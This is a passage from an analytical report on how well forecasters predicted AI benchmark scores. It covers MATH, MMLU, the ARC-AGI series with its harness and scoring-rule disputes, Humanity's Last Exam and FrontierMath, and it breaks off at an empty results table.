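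The last forecasts before these questions closed show very little skill, even though they look excellent, because relevant scores were already public. On Barnett's question, Metaculus recorded a final median of 95.05%, with half of the distribution between 92.9% and 97.2%, months after o1's score became public. On Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the final median for 2023 was 86.6%, 0.2 points from the result, which OpenAI had already announced. A commenter under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* quoted an earlier median of 83%. Comparisons of forecasters have to use predictions made before the score came out, and a headline figure for accuracy at closing can hide whether they were.

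When scores are near the ceiling, forecasters also have to predict the effect of errors in the test. At one point Metaculus showed a median forecast of 94.6% for a later MMLU score, slightly above the ceiling of about 93% set by the test's faulty questions.

Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* explains that its researchers continued to use MATH but ran only the 1,324 hardest test problems, because models had not yet saturated those. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported in 2021 that GPT-2 scored around 4% at that level, so forecasters still had a starting point for the trend. Models later saturated these problems too, and mathematicians wrote FrontierMath.

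### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament that supplied Steinhardt's experts and superforecasters ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organizers then merged these groups for a second debate, and everyone could revise their forecasts afterward. The organizers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

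Google released Minerva around the time people were making their first forecasts. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than five points above Minerva's published score, though they later raised their forecasts. The AI experts' forecasts were never that low, and their final median was 80%. Steinhardt suspected that the experts had simply heard about Minerva in time.

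Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* gives the average probability that each group assigned to what eventually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
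| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In the first three rows, even a good forecaster may give only a modest probability to the correct range, because a benchmark score can take many values. The direction of the errors is more informative, since both groups underestimated the scores on all three tests.

The Olympiad forecasts are easier to judge. If we treat the question as yes-or-no, the superforecasters' 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts did better, but both groups thought the result was unlikely.

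The results fit Steinhardt's provisional ranking of experts above superforecasters, but they don't show that experts are better at predicting technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and that the experts did worse. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

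By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known. On these questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both far outperformed educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm and none that they beat the trend algorithm.

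The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the algorithms did well partly because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. MATH scores rose quickly, so the algorithms' success does not mean that forecasters should have extrapolated from past data on the AI questions. Someone who assumed in July 2022 that the record would not change would have predicted 50.3% for 2024, but within a year the record was 19 points higher.

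An extrapolation would have depended almost entirely on whether it included Minerva's result of June 30, 2022. Until then, the best MATH score had barely moved since March 2021, so the trend pointed to almost no progress. With Minerva's result included, a straight line reaches 100% around the start of 2024. A curve that levels off near 100% would be more sensible, but one jump gives a forecaster very little basis for choosing its shape.

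Accuracy on the 38 questions also had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. So far, then, a good forecast of MATH scores is little reason to trust someone's long-term views. More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including one that depends on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists.

### The Metaculus AI progress tournament

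A tournament with more questions about AI seems at first to contradict these findings. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned it from Metaculus in 2019. Forecasters predicted 111 outcomes between six months and more than six years ahead, and 69 of these had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias by finding the percentile of each forecast at which the true value fell. If forecasts are unbiased, the true values should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with about as many below the 20th as above the 80th. They were spread evenly across all 69 questions, but this was because errors on different subjects canceled out. When Prieto separated the questions by subject, forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research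 papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, though chance could explain that.

One possible explanation is that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lag behind. Prieto was cautious about this explanation because some of the other questions had little to do with AI progress. Several were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers may depend on conference deadlines, and the biggest forecasting errors on computing came from a temporary rise in the price of graphics chips. He was about 80% confident that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, and he thought they had probably begun to adjust.

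The forecasters' accuracy was modest. Prieto used a logarithmic score that is zero for a forecast spread evenly over the possible answers and rises by one each time the probability on the right answer doubles. The average score was 0.70, so the forecasters typically gave the right answer about 1.6 times the probability an even spread would. The average for all numerical questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or about 4.5 times.

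Peter Mühlbacher, who worked for Metaculus, called this comparison a bit unfair because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which is unusual on the site. The final medians on MATH and MMLU support his point, since they show how accurate a crowd can look when a question stays open after the news. But Prieto found that, within the tournament, scores were no worse on questions with a longer gap between closing and the answer.

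### Correcting an error on the same scale

Forecasters changed their predictions in response to the 2022 miss. The Metaculus questions included a note that the earlier results had fallen well outside the Hypermind intervals. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, one participant cited the gap between the forecast of 12.7% and the result of 50.3% as a warning not to underestimate future progress. In 2021, Steinhardt had been surprised by a forecast of 52% for 2025. A year later, his own median forecast for 2024 was 80.7%.

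Forecasters could easily correct for their earlier errors because the test questions had not changed. They could use the 38-point miss on MATH in 2022 to adjust their MATH forecasts for 2023, whereas a new test would have given them no earlier errors to correct.

It is less certain how much of the improvement in 2023 came from learning, because the task had also become easier. The MATH record rose by 43 points in the first period and by 19 in the second. After Minerva, no forecast could be more than 50 points too low on MATH or 33 points too low on MMLU. Hypermind's forecasters had the same information and the same scale, but they underestimated MMLU a second time.

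### Calculators, code and what counted as a score

People can disagree about which results count even when a test stays the same. In August 2023, soon after the second round closed, researchers reported 84.3% on MATH using a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. A reader asked Steinhardt whether this counted towards the later forecasts.

One of the test's authors answered that it did not, pointing to a no-calculator rule from early 2022 in the comments under Barnett's question. Steinhardt saw nothing in the text of his own Metaculus question that ruled out the result.

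The argument for the rule was that code changes what some of the problems measure. On many problems from one of the source competitions, a program can find the answer by trying a thousand possibilities. A correct answer then shows that the model can write a short script, but reveals little about its mathematical problem-solving. The competitions also ban calculators, and the students in the original study worked by hand, so a score with code was not comparable with theirs. The same author did not object to calculators on MMLU, since many of its source exams allow them.

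Others replied that a calculator runs on the same hardware as the model, and that a network could in principle contain a calculator. They also thought that forecasters trying to anticipate what AI would be able to do should count the tools it would have. The author answered that exams without calculators still allow mental arithmetic, and that the line between a model with tools and one without is clear enough to apply.

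Both sides had reasonable but different questions in mind. The no-calculator rule suits someone asking how well models reason unaided, while a forecaster interested in practical consequences would do better to allow code. The mistake was leaving the rule in a comment thread, where people making predictions on another page could easily miss it.

Rules about training data had a similar effect. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excluded models that developers had specifically trained on data from the test, but accepted scores that developers officially announced for unreleased models. This gave insiders an advantage. One participant in both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months. On MATH, the paper that reported the 69.6% record also described a method that raised accuracy by about ten points, but Steinhardt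 did not count that result because the method used training data that the rules excluded.

The best MATH score in the summer of 2023 was about 70%, 80% or 84%, depending on the rules. Steinhardt's median forecast for June 2024 was 80.7%. Models had passed that forecast ten months early if they were allowed to use code, but otherwise the last undisputed record was still eleven points below it.

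## The three versions of ARC-AGI

The best MATH score of 2023 varied by about fourteen points depending on the rules about code and training data. A similar choice of rules in 2026 raised one model's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, from 62.7% to 99.9%. The ARC-AGI series also differs from MATH and MMLU in that its makers plan to replace each version. They have released three versions since 2019 and are preparing a fourth. They argue that replacement is part of how the series measures progress, while critics say the target moves whenever AI reaches it.

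### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, introduced the first version in 2019 alongside his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or by building in knowledge of the task. He defined a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how efficiently it turns what it already knows and has practiced into skill at tasks it has not met before. His full formula averages over many tasks and courses of training, but its core is a ratio:

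generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, experience is its practice, and generalization difficulty is how far the task departs from that practice. If two systems reach the same level of skill, the one that needed less knowledge and practice is more intelligent.

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 apply this idea. Each one shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules draw only on what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and can be symmetrical. In one of the public training puzzles, the new grid and its correct answer look like this, with # for a colored cell:

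```
Input      Answer

# . #      # . # . . . # . #
# . #      # . # . . . # . #
# # .      # # . . . . # # .
           # . # . . . # . #
           # . # . . . # . #
           # # . . . . # # .
           # . # # . # . . .
           # . # # . # . . .
           # # . # # . . . .
```

The large grid contains a copy of the whole small grid at each position where the small grid has a colored cell, and the rest stays blank. Most people see this rule after an example or two. Memorizing it would not help with the next puzzle, which has a different rule.

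### Version 1 and the jump to o3

Scores rose slowly for years. The program that won the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The record was still around 34% in early 2024, although developers had by then scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, the paper on the second version. Two people who tried the private puzzles had scored 97% and 98%.

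Chollet and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, founded the ARC Prize Foundation in 2024 and offered more than $1 million in prizes. The best eligible entry that year scored 53.5%. It used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each puzzle before the model answers. On December 20, the foundation announced that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7% on 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing.

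Few people had put numbers on such a result in advance. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, came close in June 2024. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This method scored about 50% on a public set. He gave a 70% chance that three top engineers with a year and $10 million of computing could get GPT-4o past typical untrained crowdworkers. Nobody ran that experiment, so the forecast can't be scored, but he was clearly right that systems built on language models had a lot of room to improve.

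Chollet had long held that larger language models alone would not solve the puzzles. That view has held up, as the foundation reported in 2026 that models which answer without reasoning first still did poorly on version 1. But the record rose from 34% to 87.5% within a year, so anyone who took the earlier flat trend to mean that AI was decades from solving the puzzles was badly wrong.

In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet wrote that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He added that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on version 2, even with heavy computing, while a smart person would score above 95%. He also wrote that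 AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

### Version 2

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. It keeps the colored grids but combines several rules in one puzzle, or makes the meaning of a symbol depend on its surroundings. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure people could solve every one. Participants averaged about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for version 1.

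On ARC-AGI-2, models' scores fell back to near zero. eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'* lists launch scores of 1.3% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.0% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which differed from the preview, scored about 3%. Chollet's forecast of "below 30%" was correct but very loose. Anyone who took it as a rough estimate would have expected o3 to score several times higher.

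*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. By July 24, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, and 97.5% on version 1, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Small offline systems soon reached similar scores. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) describes the competition results of December 4, in which Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles and three other teams also passed 85%.

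*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the extensive engineering behind one of the leading entries. Frieder compressed an open model with 176 billion parameters to fit on four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another inspected and revised their answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard in a twelve-hour run without internet access.

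The prize rules changed between versions. The foundation set an 85% threshold for its grand prize on version 1, and no eligible team reached it. In its post on o3, the foundation promised to keep running the competition until an efficient, open-source system scored 85%, but from 2025 teams had to reach that score on version 2's harder puzzles. The o3 preview could not have won, since it was neither open-source nor cheap. Still, a bet on when someone would win "the ARC grand prize" would have changed its meaning in March 2025, even though the threshold stayed at 85%.

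### Version 3 and its scoring rule

ARC-AGI-3, released on March 25, 2026, replaces the static puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In one game, the player must discover that one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and that the aim is to copy a small picture in the corner. Each game has several levels, and in later levels the player must combine what they learned in earlier ones.

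The makers wanted to measure how quickly a player learns, so they count actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, it scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. The foundation stops a run when the AI has used five times the human median on a level, so the AI scores at least 4% on any level it completes. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the score and the last is worth a third.

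Under this rule, early progress adds only a few points. An AI that completes only the first of five levels in every game scores between 0.3% and 6.7% overall. Later progress adds much more, since going from twice the baseline to the baseline raises a level's score from 25% to 100%. Steady improvement in learning can therefore look like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden jump in scores.

ARC Prize's launch slogan, in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), was that humans score 100% and frontier AI scores 0.26%. The human figure means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it on their first try. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people completed 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. OpenAI later estimated from the logs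 of these attempts that the average tester would score 48%.

In April, three weeks after launch, the foundation revised the baseline. It had been using the second-best player on each level, which rewarded luck, because on at least one level an early blind choice could rule out the shortest route. The foundation switched to the median player among those who finished. It also raised the maximum score an AI can earn on a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would not ruin the score for an otherwise excellent game.

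Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 10, 12, 16 and 20 actions and an AI needs 24. The AI scores (10/24)², or 17%, under the old rule and (12/24)², or 25%, under the new one. The foundation put the overall effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is negligible next to today's scores but was about as large as the best model's score in April. The change made the test slightly easier and came before any model was close to passing, so it is hard to see as an attempt to keep AI from succeeding.

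### From 0.43% to 99.9%

For the first two months models made almost no progress. The foundation's April paper lists Claude Opus 4.6 in first place with 0.50%. On May 1, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 only 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) announced a record of 1.5% on June 1. The record then rose fast:

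| Date in 2026 | Model | Score in the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| June 1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

A linear extrapolation from the scores available on May 1 would have predicted no progress. Four months later the highest score was more than a hundred times higher. The scoring rule makes the change look more sudden than it was, but the models' behavior changed too. Researchers at the foundation read 160 records of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing, and found that the models identified what individual keys did without working out how the game worked. By its fourth move in the paint game, Opus 4.7 had seen the bucket turn, and by its sixth it had seen paint pour, but it never combined the two observations. Models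 also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout. Sometimes a wrong theory happened to get them through a level, and they applied it to the next one.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how, by September, the model was keeping precise notes in its own shorthand on the positions of objects, the rules it had confirmed and the moves it planned. It scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness that used OpenAI's memory features.

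### What the harnesses change

A harness is the software around a model during a test. It controls what information the model receives and keeps, and what actions it can take. The foundation's standard harness is deliberately plain and is the same for every developer's model. It gives the model the current frame and a record of earlier turns, including any notes the model wrote in its replies, but no extra tools.

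OpenAI objected to this setup in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained that OpenAI's models reason privately before each reply, and that the harness threw this reasoning away after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn from its old moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the private reasoning from turn to turn and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarizes a long history and continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

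This casts some doubt on the foundation's diagnosis in May, when its researchers faulted GPT-5.5 for naming the right idea and then moving on to others without committing to a plan. A model that cannot access its earlier reasoning might well do that, regardless of its ability to learn.

News reports such as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared OpenAI's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier. But OpenAI had used the 25 public games, while the foundation had tested Opus 5 on the 55 semi-private ones, so the two figures don't show which model was better. The foundation has also given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its April paper calls the public games "materially easier", while its current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

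In his answer to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, provided that the foundation reported settings and costs clearly. The foundation had good reason to exclude custom harnesses. In its early tests, one built by researchers at Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 99% on the public games in July with a harness that made models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. When a game scored below 80, they reran it with a stronger model and kept the better result.

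From September the foundation reported scores for both the standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" harness with the developer's own memory features. These features made a large difference to Astra's results. In the standard harness it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning OpenAI's settings allowed. With the adapter it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off, and most runs cost about half as much or less.

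The choice also changes which model leads. By December, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Gemini 4 Argon had scored 97.5% and 49.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard harness with 81.2%. A forecasting question about the best ARC-AGI-3 score of 2026 could therefore resolve at 81.2% or at 100%. The foundation's paper would not have clearly settled the matter for someone writing the question in April. In it, the foundation promised that the official leaderboard would use no harness, but also allowed models to use any tools their developers ran behind the API, the interface through which customers reach a model. OpenAI's memory settings are arguably such a tool.

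In April, the paper predicted that the best general ideas from independent harnesses would end up inside developers' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had before. The memory features fit that prediction well.

The foundation has also not kept to its cost limit. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) gives Knoop's reason for limiting each run to $10,000, which was to stop developers from buying high scores with computing, as happened with the o3 preview at roughly $2,000 per puzzle. The foundation's policy still states that no semi-private run can exceed the limit, but every Astra run it published in September cost more, between about $17,000 and $50,000. A forecaster who took the policy literally would have to discard both the 62.7% and the 99.9%.

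### The prediction about action efficiency

The foundation reported that one of its own predictions had failed. Before launch, its researchers had expected action efficiency to remain a difference between people and AI. They thought that even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration than a person. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

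The researchers now describe the pattern as close to all-or-nothing. Programs that search blindly still waste actions, but once a leading model understands a game, it plays about as efficiently as a person or better. The human baseline is the median for people who finished the level, so Astra outperformed the typical successful player. On many games, only a minority of players succeeded.

The foundation deserves credit for publishing the miss. But its account of the hypothesis was written after the result and includes no probability, so nobody can tell how confident the team had been. The scoring rule is better evidence of what the team believed, because squaring the ratio of actions makes sense mainly if you expect AI systems to finish levels inefficiently and want to penalize them for it.

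### A moving target or a shrinking gap

Critics can point out that Chollet's puzzles stood for years as a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, until AI solved them and the makers released harder ones. AI solved those too, and the makers switched to games. AI has now solved the games, and a fourth version is on the way. In July, when the record on version 3 was still below 10%, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* asked whether the low scores would come to seem unimportant once models had better memories, a question that looked prescient two months later.

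The makers reply that the series was never one fixed target. They aim to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level general intelligence. Their April paper calls this gap "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions as AI improves. On this view, each solved version shows that the gap has narrowed, and the next one is meant to measure what remains.

In December 2024, before any model had taken version 2 and fifteen months before version 3, Chollet wrote that AGI arrives when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. This supports the makers on an important point, because the criterion already implies a series of tests. The foundation has also kept and credited the old scores. It called o3 a breakthrough and said in September that Astra "clears this bar". Under the definition used in this report, replacing a test while accepting that AI passed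 it does not count as moving the goalposts.

No score can satisfy the criterion. It is met only when the makers try to write a new test and fail, and they judge both the attempt and what counts as easy. Based on the human data, the standard for "easy" seems to have loosened. People took half a minute over a puzzle in version 1 and five minutes in version 2. In version 3 a successful player typically needed eight minutes for a game, though each game has several levels, and most attempts at the public games failed. We would expect this if the gap between people and AI were shrinking, because the makers would have to look harder for tasks that people can do and AI can't. But it also means that "easy for humans" now describes tasks that many individual people can't do.

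Each version has also lasted less time than the one before. Version 1 held out for five years, Knoop already considered version 2 saturated a year after its release, and version 3 lasted a little over five months, if one counts the adapter. Developers' better preparation for the tests may explain part of this trend. The foundation believes that this happened with the first two versions, by accident or design. Its best evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly translated numbers into the colors that ARC puzzles use, though the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colors. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* calls targeted training a plausible reason for Opus 5's leap on version 3 as well.

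The color slip proves that the model had seen ARC data, which is unsurprising because thousands of people have discussed the public puzzles online. It doesn't prove that the model had seen the private answers, or that it would have failed without the exposure. The competition results make simple leakage less likely, since the teams ran their systems offline on puzzles that the foundation had never sent to a developer. They cannot rule out the foundation's subtler concern, that a developer might generate and solve so many similar puzzles that little about a new one is unfamiliar to the model. If that happened, it would be a fair reason to discount a high score.

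The makers' position is weakest on what passing the benchmark would mean. In September the foundation wrote that it had made clear at launch that saturating version 3 would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its launch announcement contains no such warning, though someone may have given one at the launch event. The announcement contrasts humans at 100% with AI at 0.26%. In April the foundation introduced its human data by writing, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It also described the official leaderboard as a way for the public to sense how close AI was to human-level general intelligence.

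These statements are compatible, because passing could be necessary for AGI without being sufficient. A low score would then rule out AGI, but a high score would leave the question open. The foundation still writes that a future AGI should be able to solve version 3 in the standard harness, which fits that interpretation. But readers in April heard mostly about what the low score showed, and much less about how little a high score would show.

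Knoop had gone further on launch day, arguing, according to TBPN Digest, that version 3 would likely signal when agents could work effectively in open-ended domains they had never seen. After Astra's result, the foundation stressed that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike the real world. Of all the statements on record, this comes closest to moving the goalposts, because the limitation already existed in March but appeared prominently only after the signal Knoop described had arrived.

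Knoop also credited the earlier versions with predictive power, since version 1 was beaten when reasoning models appeared and version 2 when coding agents became capable. In both cases, the score rose at the same time as the ability it supposedly predicted. The puzzles may have shown these changes more clearly than other tests did, which is useful, but a forecaster needed to know about the changes beforehand. Hindsight may have influenced these claims, as well as similar claims about the other benchmarks.

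Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Chollet's 2024 criterion required tasks that ordinary people find easy, and most people do not find it easy to come up with new ideas. Unless the foundation again shows that untrained people can pass, a low AI score on the new test would not be evidence of the gap he described.

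## Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath

Unlike the ARC puzzles, which were meant to be easy for people, Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath consist of questions that hardly anyone can answer outside their own field. FrontierMath came out in November 2024 and Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Initially, the best model scored 8% on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam and under 2% on FrontierMath. By late 2026, the records were 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

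Models scored low on both benchmarks at launch, but for different reasons. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that models could answer, while FrontierMath's problems were written by mathematicians to take a specialist hours or days. A forecaster who treats the launch score on Humanity's Last Exam simply as a measure of how far AI still had to go will misread it, because excluding those questions lowered the score.

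### Keeping the questions that models failed

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI gathered questions for Humanity's Last Exam from nearly 1,000 experts, who competed for $500,000 in prizes. According to Epoch AI, the finished test has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. About 80% need an exact answer and the rest are multiple choice. One question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

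Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested each question for *Humanity's Last Exam* on several leading models of 2024, including GPT-4o, before sending it to human reviewers. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could still go forward if one model got it right, because that model might have guessed. The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions reached expert review.

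So experts who were trying to stump the models failed in roughly four out of five attempts. This is only a rough measure of the models' pass rate, because an expert could revise a question and try again, and one model's success was usually enough to rule a question out. But it gives a very different impression of the models of 2024 than the 8% from the same project.

Despite the test's name, Phan and colleagues did not expect it to last. They thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. They called it the "final" closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, reasoning that once models could answer such questions, there would be little point in writing more. The abstract of the version in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, replaces "final" with "expert-level".

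Progress was slower than predicted, at least on the public leaderboard. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a paper on another reasoning test, reported a top score there of about 38% in February 2026, and Lee reported 44.7% in April. Test makers have more often underestimated the pace of progress, as the MATH paper did. However, the prediction used the word "plausible" rather than a probability, and it did not specify whether a model could use tools.

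Phan and colleagues also wrote in the original paper that a high score alone would not show that a model could do research independently or was artificial general intelligence. People who play down the 2026 scores for that reason are applying a limit that the exam's makers stated when models were still failing the exam.

### Problems for mathematicians

FrontierMath sets difficulty by human standards. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes original, unpublished problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the first three tiers range from undergraduate problems to ones for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. A model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short function that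 returns the answer so that a program can grade it.

Epoch AI's description of FrontierMath includes no step that removes problems because a model solved them. Unlike the rule for Humanity's Last Exam, the procedure therefore doesn't force the starting score towards zero. Some selection could still occur, since a mathematician who sees a chatbot solve a draft problem will probably write a different one.

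According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm's blog, every model scored under 2% on FrontierMath at its launch in November 2024. The original paper analyzed 119 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, so a score under 2% meant at most two correct answers. Terence Tao, one of the mathematicians Epoch AI consulted, expected the problems to resist AI for at least several years. Within sixteen months, a model solved about half of the problems in the first three tiers. Within two years, another solved nearly all of Tier 4, which was added after Tao's prediction.

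### How the filter bends a trend

A hypothetical set of 1,000 questions illustrates the effect of keeping only those a model fails. On any attempt, the model has a 10% chance of solving each question in one half of the set and a 60% chance of solving each question in the other half, so it would average 35% overall. The model tries each question once, and only the questions it fails are kept.

The filter keeps 450 of the 500 hard questions and 200 of the 500 easier ones, which the model happened to miss. The model's score on these 650 questions in the filtering run is 0% by construction. If the same model runs again, it should solve 45 of the hard ones and 120 of the easier ones, which is 165 out of 650, or about 25%.

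A second independent filter removes more of the lucky survivors:

| Filters | Questions left | Score on a fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 35% |
| One | 650 | 25% |
| Two | 485 | 18% |
| Five | 300 | 11% |

If someone records the 0% as the launch score and the fresh run three months later as the next data point, the line through them climbs 25 points a quarter and reaches 100% a year after launch, even though the model has not changed.

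The example assumes that attempts are independent, that the probability of answering a given question correctly stays fixed, and that every filter model has the same probability on each question as the model tested later. Real models violate all these assumptions. If a model gave the same answer every time, there would be no rebound. If several models tend to fail on the same questions, adding a second one to the filter removes fewer questions than in the table. A new model that is no better overall but has different strengths would score higher than the filter model. If its successes were independent of the old model's, it would score the full 35%.

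Models do vary from run to run. In Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of simple questions correctly on one attempt, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and close variants. FrontierMath supplies a case with hard problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro that each solved six of the 48 private problems, but not the same six. Together they solved eight. If the first run had been a filter, it would have removed six problems and left 42, and the second run would have solved two of those, or about 5%. (The two runs used different software, so chance may not explain the whole difference.)

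The rebound was small for Humanity's Last Exam. The published scores came from new runs rather than the filtering runs, and GPT-4o, which had helped to reject questions, scored 2.7% on the finished test. Questions that models answered correctly on the new runs stayed in the test. "Humanity's Last Exam" explains that models answer inconsistently and warns that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress. A point or two could change the order of the early leaderboard, so some of its movement may have reflected only this inconsistency.

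The filter can't explain the later rise in scores, because it changed the questions only once, before launch. In the example, rerunning an equally able model can't raise its score above the 35% it would have got on the unfiltered set. To go from 8% to 74.2%, models had to become able to answer questions that earlier models had almost always got wrong.

### Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 74.2%

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
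|---|---|---|---|
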